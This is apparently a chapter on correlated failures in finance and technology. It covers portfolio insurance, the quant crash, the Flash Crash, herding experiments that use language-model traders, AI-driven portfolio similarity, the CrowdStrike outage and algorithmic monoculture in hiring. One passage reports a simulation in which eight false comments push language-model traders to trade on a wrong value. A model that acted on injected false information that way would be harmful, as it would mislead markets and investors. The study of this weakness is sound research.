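The choice of the Gaussian copula was at most a minor cause of the crisis. If the agencies had used a formula that assigned a higher probability to extreme events, but had still assumed that house prices would keep rising, they would have approved somewhat smaller AAA slices, and the issuers would then have searched for weaknesses in the new formula. Li's version of the copula mattered even less, because the agencies had only partly adopted it by 2008.

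Changing the inputs would have made a bigger difference. If the agencies had allowed for a national fall in house prices and treated similar mortgage slices as likely to fail together, most of the twice-sliced securities could not have earned a AAA rating. Many investors could not have bought them, and lenders would have found it harder to sell risky mortgages. The shared ratings therefore helped cause the build-up of bad loans and also amplified the losses. However, the agencies might not have stuck to stricter models, because at least one of them readily overrode the model it had.

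If the ratings had been just as bad but firms had had much less short-term debt, the losses would still have been severe, but fewer firms would have faced a run. A shared model therefore cannot by itself explain the collapse. Executives who had bought the securities without analysing them, or taken on debts that left no room for error, were largely making an excuse when they blamed the formula.

Banks had more than one way to estimate the risk of mortgage CDOs. Goldman Sachs used market prices, while other banks and the rating agencies used historical defaults. Goldman began to leave the subprime market late in 2006. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that its different method may partly explain that decision, though lawsuits against the bank prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

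## Do trading programs fail together more than human traders do?

The rating models of 2008 produced opinions that people took months or years to act on. A trading program can place its own orders, so a weakness that many programs share can move prices within minutes. The usual evidence is the stock market crash of October 1987, the losses of computer-driven funds in August 2007 and the Flash Crash of May 2010. In all three, programs made many firms sell at the same time, but human decisions also contributed. People had also crashed markets just as badly before trading programs existed.

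### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell 22.6%, still its biggest one-day percentage fall. Many pension funds were using *portfolio insurance*, a strategy that protected them against losses by selling shares as the market fell and buying as it rose. The economists Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein had derived it from the theory behind Black–Scholes. The strategy copied the payoff of a put option, which is the right to sell shares at a fixed price. Funds used it because large, long-lasting put options were hard to buy.

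Suppose a fund wants the return on 100 shares priced at $100, with protection for a year against the price falling below $90. If volatility is 20% and the interest rate is zero, it should hold 100 × N(d₁) shares and keep the rest of its money in cash.

| Share price | Shares to hold | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| $110 | 87 | buy 14 |
| $100 | 73 | none |
| $90 | 54 | sell 19 |
| $80 | 31 | sell 42 |

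The formula assumes that the fund's own trades don't move the price. This is reasonable for one fund, but not for hundreds that follow the same rule. If a fall makes insured funds sell, their selling lowers the price further and the rule tells them to sell again. Let k be the extra fall that their selling causes for each 1% drop. An initial fall then grows to:

total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − k)

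If k is 0.4, a 10% fall becomes about 17%, and if k is 0.6, it becomes 25%.

The official inquiry's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms* (1988), usually called the Brady report, estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares. The market fell by about 10% in the week before the crash. Under their models, portfolio insurers should then have sold at least $12 billion, but they had sold less than $4 billion by Friday evening. On Monday they sold about $6 billion more in shares and futures (contracts to trade at a later date). Other firms knew these sales were coming and sold first.

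In *The International Crash of October 1987*, Richard Roll (1988) disputed the emphasis on trading programs. He compared 23 national stock markets and found that 19 had fallen by more than 20% that month. The American fall was one of the smallest, although portfolio insurance was rare elsewhere. This is good evidence that a crash didn't require portfolio insurance, but it doesn't show that the strategy was harmless, because panic in New York could have spread to countries that had no insured funds. Robert Shiller surveyed investors just after the crash and found that falling prices had influenced them more than any item of news. Many people were evidently following an informal rule much like that of portfolio insurance.

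Gennotte and Leland (1990) offered a way to reconcile the two views in *Market Liquidity, Hedging, and Crashes*. Other traders could not tell whether a seller was following a mechanical rule or had bad news about the economy. If they assumed bad news, they would refuse to buy, so fairly small mechanical sales could cause a large fall in prices. On this account, the programs supplied some of the selling, but much of the fall came from people misreading those sales.

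The crash of 1929 shows that human traders could sell together on a large scale without trading programs. The Dow lost 12.8% on 28 October and another 11.7% the next day, or 23% over the two days. Many investors had borrowed to buy shares and pledged the shares as security. When prices fell, brokers demanded more cash and sold the shares of customers who couldn't pay. These margin calls, like portfolio insurance, followed a rule that forced people to sell because prices had fallen, but clerks applied it by hand. Investors without debts also sold because they were afraid. The market took two days to fall as far as it did in one day in 1987, a modest difference.

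### The quant funds of August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by computer lost large sums within three days. They bought shares that their models rated as cheap and *sold short* those rated as expensive, meaning they borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Holding both kinds of position should have largely protected them from a fall in the whole market, but the market rose on the first two days of their losses.

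In *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo (2007) reconstructed the losses by simulating a simple strategy, because they had no records of the funds' trades. The strategy bought the previous day's worst-performing stocks and sold short the best. It lost 1.16% on 7 August, 2.83% on 8 August and 2.86% on 9 August, then gained 5.92% on 10 August.

Debt turned these moderate losses into large ones. The strategy's average daily profit had shrunk from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as more investors pursued the same opportunities, and funds borrowed more to keep their returns up. A fund that held $4 of shares and $4 of short positions for every $1 of its own money would have been down 25% after the first three days, but only 7% after the fourth if it had kept its positions. Funds whose managers or lenders insisted on cutting risk on Thursday evening missed the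 recovery.

Khandani and Lo suggest that one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on mortgages. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then sold too, which spread the losses further. The quick recovery supports this explanation, because bad news about the companies would have lowered prices for longer. But it remains a hypothesis, since nobody has published the trades that would identify the first seller.

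The funds' shared weakness was in their holdings and debts. Separate teams had studied the same history of share prices and found the same patterns, much as separate programmers make the same mistakes on a hard problem. But people can also crowd into the same trade, as credit traders had done by May 2005. Programs may make this crowding more likely, but neither episode shows by how much.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

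The Flash Crash was much faster. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, by the two American market regulators (2010), reports that at 2:32 PM a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

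High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon tried to sell them. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts with one another and other firms, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. These trades raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few of them came from anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. At 2:45 PM the exchange automatically stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices then stopped falling and began to recover.

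By then the trouble had spread to individual shares. Many firms' programs had paused when prices moved abnormally, which left some shares with almost no buyers. A few trades went through at a penny, and others at $100,000. At its lowest, the Dow was almost 1,000 points below the previous day's close. Most prices had recovered by about 3 PM, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

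The fund's program and the high-frequency traders' programs had different jobs, and the interaction between them set off a cascade. The common-mode failure came when many trading firms paused for the same reason at the same time. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes the episode as a case of algorithms with similar heuristics failing together, which fits only the pauses. Pausing could protect a single firm, but it did harm when many firms paused together, as with the driverless cars that stopped in Wuhan.

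The exchange that runs the futures market disputed the regulators' focus on a single seller. The fund accounted for less than 9% of trading while its program ran, and it sold more than half of its contracts after prices had begun to recover. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) found in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not change their usual behaviour when prices fell. They had never held large positions for long, so they were not going to absorb a large sale that day. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and American prosecutors said his orders had contributed to the crash. These accounts differ about who started the crash, but each includes at least one person's decision about what a program should do.

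A fast failure is not necessarily worse than a slow one. Prices recovered from the 2010 Flash Crash the same afternoon, whereas the Dow did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954. The Great Depression explains most of that delay, but the speed of the Flash Crash also helped, because prices recovered before anyone had time to go bankrupt.

### How often do professionals follow the herd?

Experimenters can compare people and programs in the same market, a comparison these episodes don't provide. They usually study *herding*, in which a trader copies others instead of acting on their own information. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) give the example of an investor who would have invested but decides not to after finding that others have decided against it. Two people who sell because they read the same bad news are not herding, even though their sales are correlated.

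Cipriani and Guarino (2008), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, recruited 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London and put them in groups of eight. Each group traded an asset that was equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader received a private signal, either good or bad news, that was right 70% of the time. Traders took turns to buy, sell or do nothing, and everyone could see what the earlier traders had done. Before seeing their signal, traders had to say what they would do if it was good and if it was bad, so the experimenters could see directly who ignored it.

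In one version, the price fully reflected each trade. After two purchases, it would be 84. A trader with bad news should then value the asset at 70 and sell, while one with good news should value it at 93 and buy. Traders therefore never gain by ignoring their news.

In the other version, the price moved slowly, because it was calculated on the assumption that there was probably no news and that most trades were random. After two purchases the price would be only 58. A trader who knows that there is news, and that the earlier buyers were very probably acting on it, should value the asset at 69 even after a bad signal, and so does best by copying them. Everyone after that has the same reason to buy, so their trades reveal nothing more about their signals, and the group can go on buying a worthless asset.

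The professionals seldom herded in the first version, and some went against the crowd, which the theory could not explain. They herded more in the second version, but less than the theory predicted. Alevy, Haigh and List (2006), in *Information Cascades*, found that traders from the Chicago Board of Trade judged the quality of public signals better than students did, so experience seems to affect when people follow others.

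Real markets may contain even less herding of this kind. Cipriani and Guarino (2015), in a later summary also titled *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, fitted a similar model to trading in one company's shares. On average, about 1% of traders were herd buyers on days with bad news, and about 2% were herd sellers on days with good news. Herding still moved the price 4% further from the share's true value. These figures describe ordinary trading in 1995, not a panic like the one in 1929, and they depend on the model being right about what traders knew.

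### Language models in the same experiment

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated the London experiment with language models as the traders. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro, and took the human results from Cipriani and Guarino. The table gives each kind of behaviour as a share of all decisions, and the figures for language models are averages of the four.

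| Behaviour | Professionals, price fully adjusts | Models, price fully adjusts | Professionals, price moves slowly | Models, price moves slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 46% | 61% | 51% | 97% |
| Followed one signal, did nothing on the other | 20% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Made the same trade on either signal | 19% | 9% | 12% | 0% |
| Did nothing on either signal | 12% | Under 1% | 17% | 0% |
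| Traded against both signals | 3% | 0% | Under 1% | 0% |

The models never herded. When they made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that there might be fewer price bubbles if investors relied more on such models.

However, the models avoided herding mainly because they mistakenly ignored what earlier trades revealed about the asset's value. In nearly two-thirds of their explanations, they valued the asset using only their own signal, at 70 after good news or 30 after bad. In one round, after four sales and one purchase had brought the price down to about 16, a model bought despite a bad signal because the price was below its estimate of 30. When the price moved slowly, copying others would have been the better choice in more than a third of decisions, but the models did not do so in any of them.

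A firm that wanted to make money would try to correct this. In another version of the experiment, Hansen and Lee told the models when herding was the best choice. With the slowly moving price, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The models that banks use could therefore herd much more than those in the main experiment.

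The results also suggest that models may act alike even if they don't herd. With the slowly moving price, Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama 3 followed their signals in every decision, so any two of them with the same signal would have made the same trade. Only about half of the professionals' decisions were so predictable. This uniformity is harmless if the signals are independent. Each signal has a 30% chance of being wrong, so the chance that eight independent signals are all wrong is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. If all eight traders get their signal from the same news service, the chance that they are all wrong is 30%.

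AI might make traders' reactions to news less varied. Hansen and Lee's results support this view more than their own suggestion that AI might make reactions more varied, and they mention another experiment that supports it. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (2025), del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes had models forecast prices in laboratory markets. The models were not fully rational, but their forecasts varied less than people's did.

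A small change to the London experiment produced a common-mode failure. Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, the reverse of what most Western traders would expect. Claude 3.5 then sold on good news and bought on bad news in every decision, although the instructions explained the colours. Llama 3 also became less rational, while Claude 3.7 and Nova Pro mostly coped. The copies of Claude 3.5 had looked perfectly reliable when the price moved slowly, but they failed under a condition that contradicted their training. The newer Claude model did not share this weakness, so the problem may disappear as models improve. People might also confuse the colours, but Hansen and Lee did not test any people.

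### Do better models make more similar trades?

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied in how far the price was from the asset's true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' opinions. They gave each model every scenario five times and averaged its answers. They then estimated how strongly each model's trades depended on the gap between price and value, and removed that part to leave the model's response to everything else.

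They compared these remainders for all 21 pairs of models and found that pairs with higher general ability had more similar remainders, both when they measured ability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and when they used Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Ability and whether the models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs with MMLU-Pro and 47% with Chatbot Arena. Coming from the same company made no detectable difference.

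Correlation matters because it limits what an investor gains by combining models. If the remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the average over N models is:

variance = σ² × [(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As with the fleet of cars, the correlated part of the variance does not shrink as N grows. Ross and colleagues put the variance at 0.021 for a single model and at no less than 0.010 for any number of models combined. The average correlation is therefore about 0.48, and combining models removes at most about half of the variance.

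The evidence for a link with ability is weaker than 21 separate observations would be, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and each model appears in six pairs. One strong model that happened to agree with the others would affect six results at once. Random variation may also explain part of the pattern. If weaker models answer less consistently, their remainders contain more noise and will correlate less, even if the models have the same underlying tendencies. Averaging five answers reduces this noise but does not remove it.

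The finding about companies is weaker still. Ross and colleagues list eight models, two from each of four companies. Any seven include only three pairs from the same company, which is too few to rule out a sizeable effect. A bank that bought models from several companies might gain more protection than the result implies. The group also included small models such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 nano, and the strongest was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the pattern may not hold for more powerful models.

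A remainder is also not necessarily a mistake. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a trader may have good reasons to respond to recent prices or analysts' opinions. To see when similar behaviour does harm, they simulated a market in which language models gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The price followed the true value more closely as the number of models grew, which is unsurprising because the models received an estimate of that value, with some error, and the random traders did not.

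In another version, every model received eight false comments in each round, all saying that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high and telling the model to trade on a lower figure. In markets with only language models, the price was then on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in markets with only random traders. When the comments were general and mixed, all the models' trades had moved the price in the right direction. With the false comments, that share fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

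The experiment shows that a shared source of false information can turn helpful traders into harmful ones. It included no human traders, so it doesn't show that language models are easier to fool than people. Eight unanimous experts might persuade most human traders too. The random traders weren't fooled, but only because they read nothing. Each simulated market also used copies of a single model, so the experiment couldn't test whether a mixture of models would have done better.

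### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Hansen and Lee's results are reassuring and those of Ross and colleagues are worrying, but the experiments differ in ways that make both plausible.

| | Hansen and Lee | Ross and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Each trader has a separate private signal | All traders see the same scenario or comments |
| What they measured | Whether a trader ignores its own signal | Whether trades are similar after allowing for the price gap |
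| Models | Four, released by early 2025 | Seven in the comparison, some of them newer |
| Human comparison | 32 professionals | None |
| Main danger | Copying other traders | Reacting alike to the same information |

Models that rely on their own information do well when that information is independent and badly when it comes from one faulty source. Traders in a real market have a mixture of both. Many firms buy the same news and data, so the conditions that Ross and colleagues simulated may be closer to a panic, while those in Hansen and Lee's simulation may be closer to an ordinary day when firms do their own research.

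Models may also herd readily when they have no information of their own. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* describes an experiment in which each agent saw the choices of all the others and then chose again. Although the agents were not told to agree, most models tended to pick the more popular option until the whole group settled on it. More capable models could keep larger groups in agreement, in some cases more than 1,000 agents. The choice had nothing to do with finance, but the result suggests that Hansen and Lee's models followed their own signals because they had them, and that a model in a confusing market might copy others.

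No experiment seems to have tested that situation in a market. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that its theory depends on AI agents relying more on the crowd in times of stress, and that nobody has yet tested whether they do.

### Can share holdings reveal the effect of AI?

In the preprint *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, Meng and Chen (2026) looked for the effect of AI in the quarterly reports in which large American investment managers list their shareholdings. The reports covered 10,957 managers and 99.5 million holdings from 2013 to 2024. Meng and Chen estimate that AI may make extreme losses 18% to 54% larger.

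The reports don't show whether a manager uses AI, so Meng and Chen treat the end of 2016 as the start of the AI period and compare portfolios before and after it. They measure the similarity of two portfolios on a scale from 0, for no shares in common, to 1, for identical proportions. Average similarity rose from 0.089 before that date to 0.100 from then up to 2022. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

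Portfolios could have become more alike for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds or of a few very large technology companies. Suppose two funds each have 10% of their money in one giant company and spread the rest equally over 90 other companies, with no other company in common. Their similarity is 0.53. If the giant's share price doubles and the others stay the same, the similarity rises to 0.82, even though neither fund has traded. The same effect could explain part of the jump to 0.131 in mid-2020, which Meng and Chen present as evidence of herding during the pandemic.

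They also counted filings with the market regulator that contain the words "artificial intelligence". The number grew from 196 in 2013 to at least 10,000 a year from 2021 on, and years with more mentions had more similar portfolios. But these filings come from companies of all kinds, and a mention of AI doesn't necessarily mean that a manager trades with it. Also, two things that grow over the same decade will usually be correlated, even if neither affects the other.

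To separate the effect of AI from these trends, Meng and Chen use a measure they call "technology receptivity". They calculate it from how much of a manager's portfolio was in the 50 most widely held securities before 2016, after allowing for size, investment style and index funds. Owning popular shares is an odd measure of interest in technology. They show that this measure, combined with how similar other managers' portfolios were becoming, predicts how similar the manager's own portfolio became. This is nearly the same as finding that managers who already owned popular shares grew more alike as everyone did, and it does not show that any of them used AI.

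Meng and Chen ran several checks that make some other explanations less likely. For example, the pattern remained among managers who did no index investing, and it disappeared when Meng and Chen counted words such as "blockchain" instead of AI terms. But they accept that the word counts measure what firms disclose rather than what they do, and they describe their causal evidence as suggestive.

The figure for extreme losses comes from a formula and not from any measured losses:

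multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, β is how strongly prices feed back into the values that the AI predicts, and λ′ is how much trades move prices. Like the formula for portfolio insurance, this one describes a fall that causes further falls. The multiplier is 1.18 if r is 0.15 and 1.54 if r is 0.35, which gives the range of 18% to 54%. Meng and Chen set φ at 0.70 based on the growing similarity of portfolios, so their estimate of the harm from AI assumes that AI caused that similarity. They also concede that their estimate of β, 0.28, may partly reflect investors learning sensibly from prices.

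Some of the preprint's figures for particular crashes need similar care. Meng and Chen explain that their model generated the figure of an 8.5% fall within 15 minutes during the collapse of Japan's Nikkei index in August 2024, because they did not have minute-by-minute trading records. The index did fall 12.4% over the day, but nothing in their data connects that fall to AI.

### Have regulators seen it happen?

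Official bodies have so far described correlation caused by AI as a possible danger but have not reported measuring it. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, warned in 2024 that wide use of AI could lead firms to adopt similar models and make markets more correlated. Meng and Chen note that the Bank of England, the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund have raised the same concern.

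The Federal Reserve's position is similar. Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, described two scenarios for AI's future, which he called hypothetical, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a speech to the Council on Foreign Relations. Hansen and Lee, Fed staff who were not speaking for the institution, say that the world is at an early stage of adopting generative AI and that its effects are "yet to be seen".

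One reason may be that few financial firms let AI act alone. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI involved fully autonomous decisions. A model can still influence many traders who make the final decision themselves, and that influence would be hard to see in trading records.

Regulators could also have missed a problem that already exists. The FSB reported in October 2025 that authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI and lacked consistent data. Two banks that rely on the same model may look independent to a supervisor who doesn't know which model they use. If both sell on the same day, the supervisor also needs to know whether they would have sold without the model.

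## When does a shared failure become a systemic collapse, and does variety prevent it?

If two banks sell the same shares on the same day, the market may absorb both sales or crash. The outcome depends largely on how the failing units affect those still working. A road network can lose several hundred cars, and a credit market several banks, as long as the rest can keep working without them.

### How failures spread

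Suppose ten power lines share a load equally and each carries 80% of its capacity. If one line fails, the other nine each carry 89%. If two fail, the remaining eight are at their limit. A third failure puts 114% on each of the last seven, and they all fail. In general, if every unit runs at a fraction u of its capacity, the system survives only while no more than a fraction 1 − u of the units have failed.

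If each line fails independently on one day in 100, three or more of the ten fail together about once in 24 years. If a tenth of each line's failures instead come from a cause that disables all of them at once, the network collapses about once in two and a half years, although each line is as reliable as before. As with the backup pumps, extra capacity would not prevent the collapses from the shared cause.

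A real example is the blackout of 14 August 2003, when about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A few overloaded lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off, and their load moved to other lines. A software fault had silenced the control room's alarms, so the operators did not know how serious the problem was. As the disturbance spread, hundreds of generators disconnected automatically to avoid damage, which left less power for everyone else. But because the generators were undamaged, most people had electricity again within a couple of days.

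Failed units can also use up capacity that the others need. A stalled car blocks a lane, and at Fort Worth a crashed truck closed the road. Units may depend on one repair service that can handle only a few at a time, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco blackout.

In finance, falling prices are the main amplifier of a shared failure. The Mercatus Center, a policy institute, describes a systemic crisis as a sudden need for cash that owners of assets cannot meet by selling fast enough at the right price. Debt makes such sales much larger. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $4 of its own capital, and its lenders insist that capital stay at 4% of assets. If its assets lose 1% of their value, the bank has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, which supports only $75 of assets. It must sell $24 worth, about a quarter of what it owns. Its sales can then force other holders of the same assets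 to sell too, as in 1987 and 2007.

### What stops the spread

Spare capacity is the most dependable way to keep a shared failure from becoming a systemic collapse, because it works even if nobody understands the failure. A bank can hold extra capital, a power grid can have spare lines, and a fleet operator can employ more remote staff than an ordinary day requires. This spare capacity is expensive and looks wasteful for years at a time.

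Stopping safely costs less, but it works only if a stopped unit leaves room for the others. Trains can wait at red signals because the signals also hold back the trains behind them, but nothing similar protects a car that stops in moving traffic.

Stock exchanges can halt trading for everyone at once. In the United States, trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pauses again at 13%, and ends for the day at 20%. The 7% limit halted trading four times in March 2020. Prices continued to fall until later that month, but the market kept working and traders had time to find cash and check their positions.

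A badly designed trading halt can add to a panic. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day when they fell 7%. Because the two limits were so close, investors had reason to sell after the pause, before the market shut. On 7 January the market closed after less than half an hour of trading, and the regulator suspended the rule that evening.

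People can also take over manually, as long as they still know how and the work can go more slowly. Airport staff can write out boarding passes, for example, but the pilots of Air France 447 had to take over immediately, in a situation they had little preparation for.

### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. The update made Falcon look for a 21st item in a list that had only 20. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the software had contained this weakness for months, but earlier updates had not triggered it because they never checked the 21st item.

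CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. This protected computers that had not yet received it, but most of the others crashed every time they restarted, so they could not download a correction. Someone usually had to start each machine in a special mode and delete the file. If this took a technician 15 minutes per computer, a company with 10,000 crashed computers and 50 technicians would need 50 hours.

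The CrowdStrike failure was extremely widespread but far from a lasting collapse. Six days later, the company said more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online. The computers were undamaged, the cause was known within hours, and one computer's crash did not cause others to crash. Many organisations also worked on paper for a while. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion, a large sum but no threat to the economy.

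Delta Air Lines' operations came closest to collapse. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, while other large American airlines recovered sooner from the same update. Delta's crew-assignment system could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so the airline kept cancelling flights after its computers were working again. Delta and CrowdStrike later went to court over who was to blame.

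The CrowdStrike failure did not affect computers with other security software, or Apple and Linux machines that ran CrowdStrike's. An airline with two kinds of computer at its check-in desks would have kept some desks open. But variety helps only where one unit can do another's job. If a flight needs both a check-in system and a crew system, and each runs different software that fails on 1% of days, the flight is disrupted on about 2% of days. If both systems ran the same software, it would be disrupted on only 1%.

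### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even without the usual worry, an unexpected event that makes every user fail at once. In its model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own reviewer or use a more accurate algorithm that gives every user the same ranking. The firms then hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked person still available.

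In a small invented example, two firms hire from three applicants, two good and one poor. A reviewer ranks the poor applicant first 10% of the time, second 30% and last 60%. For the algorithm, the figures are 2%, 32% and 66%, so it is more likely to rank a good applicant first and the poor one last. Mistakes are otherwise random, and the two firms' reviewers judge independently. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring a good applicant.

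| | Other firm uses its reviewer | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its reviewer | 83.75% | 82.75% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 90.9% | 83.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has an 83% chance, down from 83.75% when both used reviewers.

The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If both firms use the algorithm, the second gets the runner-up from the same ranking, who is the poor applicant 32% of the time. With separate reviewers, the second firm reassesses the remaining applicants and hires the poor one only 22.5% of the time. The two firms do best together when only one uses the algorithm, but then the other has a reason to switch to it.

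Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, no matter how good the reviewers are, some more accurate algorithm will produce this trap. One condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is still better on average than its second choice. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if its competitor used a less accurate ranking. Both conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors and fail in others. In one common model, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

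The losses they calculated were small. In one case with two firms, the quality of the people hired was about 4% lower than with human reviewers. In another with three firms, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They point out that such a loss could persist unnoticed because no sudden failure draws attention to it.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that once each firm has chosen the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. In the invented example, the best arrangement is only about 4.6% better than the one the firms end up with.

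The argument starts from the total value of the people firms would hire under the best arrangement. If at least half of that value comes from people whom other firms hire first in the trap, the trap is worth at least half as much as the best arrangement. Otherwise, more than half of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, and firms could get it by switching to the advice they would have used under the best arrangement. Since they choose not to switch, they must already be getting more than half of the best arrangement's value.

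The result covers any number of firms and algorithms, but it assumes that each source is more likely to put any two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. The loss can grow without limit if there is no limit on how far the sources can violate this assumption. A rare condition may cause such a violation, because most systems may be wrong on a case nobody prepared for.

Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that results can also improve greatly when firms that share a ranking anticipate how the others will use it. A firm that expects its competitors to pursue the top applicant can look further down the list.

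### Three objections and their replies

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the case against monoculture is weaker than it appears. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, so the new one partly reassesses his own work. It considers three objections to monoculture, mainly as they apply to hiring.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared hiring algorithm changes who goes without work but has little effect on how many do. The number of jobs stays the same, and someone who comes second at one firm may be the top remaining choice at the next. They are responding to critics who say that a shared algorithm can shut someone out of every job. The simulation by Kim and colleagues left about a fifth of applicants without an interview, but this does not contradict the argument, because several firms can interview the same person and only one can employ them.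 Hedden and Raghavan think an interview that doesn't lead to a job usually has little value.

They also doubt that monoculture is more likely to exclude a whole group, such as people of one race, because people can miss out without coming last on any list. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. It seems much less likely that 90 algorithms will all be biased against the same ten people than that one will, but someone they all rank second could still get nothing if each has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, the risk to any group is the same under monoculture and variety. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group, and variety is riskier if none is.

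The second objection is that a single algorithm might give applicants too little control over their prospects, if it has already judged them, or too much, if they can learn to trick the only test. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that variety rewards people who can afford to apply to more places. An algorithm that averages many kinds of evidence would also be harder to trick. They conclude that this objection doesn't clearly favour either system.

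They take the third objection, about information, more seriously. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* models a market in which applicants also have preferences among firms. As the number of firms with independent judgements grows, almost everyone hired is among the best applicants, even if each firm judges rather badly. With a shared algorithm, adding firms does not improve the quality of those hired, although more of the successful applicants get their first choice of employer.

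That advantage of variety depends on extreme mistakes being rare. In later work, Peng and Garg found that if errors have a heavy enough tail, many independent firms can end up hiring effectively at random. An applicant can get hired if just one firm greatly overrates them, and with enough firms that happens to good and poor applicants alike.

Hedden and Raghavan's main reply is that one algorithm can pool everyone's information. They simulated 1,000 applicants and compared a single ordinary algorithm, many independent ones, and a single algorithm that averaged the independent scores. The averaging algorithm did best, followed closely by the independent ones, with the ordinary one further behind. They admit that averaging may be impractical, since someone would have to collect every firm's judgements.

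A shared system may also stop learning too soon. If a good option gives a few bad results at first, people who always choose what looks best will abandon it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups with separate records are less likely to miss the better of two options than one group with a shared record. They consider this perhaps the best argument for variety, but reply that large platforms deliberately try less promising options, and that firms cannot all hire the same person, so some must try others. In a simulation of repeated hiring, variety still led to better hires than an ordinary shared algorithm, but pooling the initial information did better than both.

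### Do the replies apply to roads and markets?

The answer to the first objection doesn't carry over to physical failures. When one firm hires an applicant, the next firm has to choose someone else, so firms that share a ranking still make different decisions. On a road, one car driving into a flood doesn't prevent the next from doing the same, and the number of accidents isn't fixed.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that lending resembles hiring because lenders have a roughly fixed amount of money to lend. This is reasonable in an ordinary year, but mortgage lending grew before 2008 as shared ratings made loans easier to sell, then shrank when the ratings lost credibility. A common model can change how many people get loans as well as which people get them.

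They also measure success by adding up the quality of everyone hired. A hundred bad hires do about the same harm whether they happen in one week or over ten years, but a hundred bank failures do more harm if they happen in one week. The main reason to want variety in finance is to avoid simultaneous failures.

The experiments on voting programs suggest that pooling information into one good model would reduce mistakes less in rare conditions than in common ones, because voting removed individual mistakes but left shared ones. A pooled model may therefore fail less often, but when it does fail, it fails for all its users.

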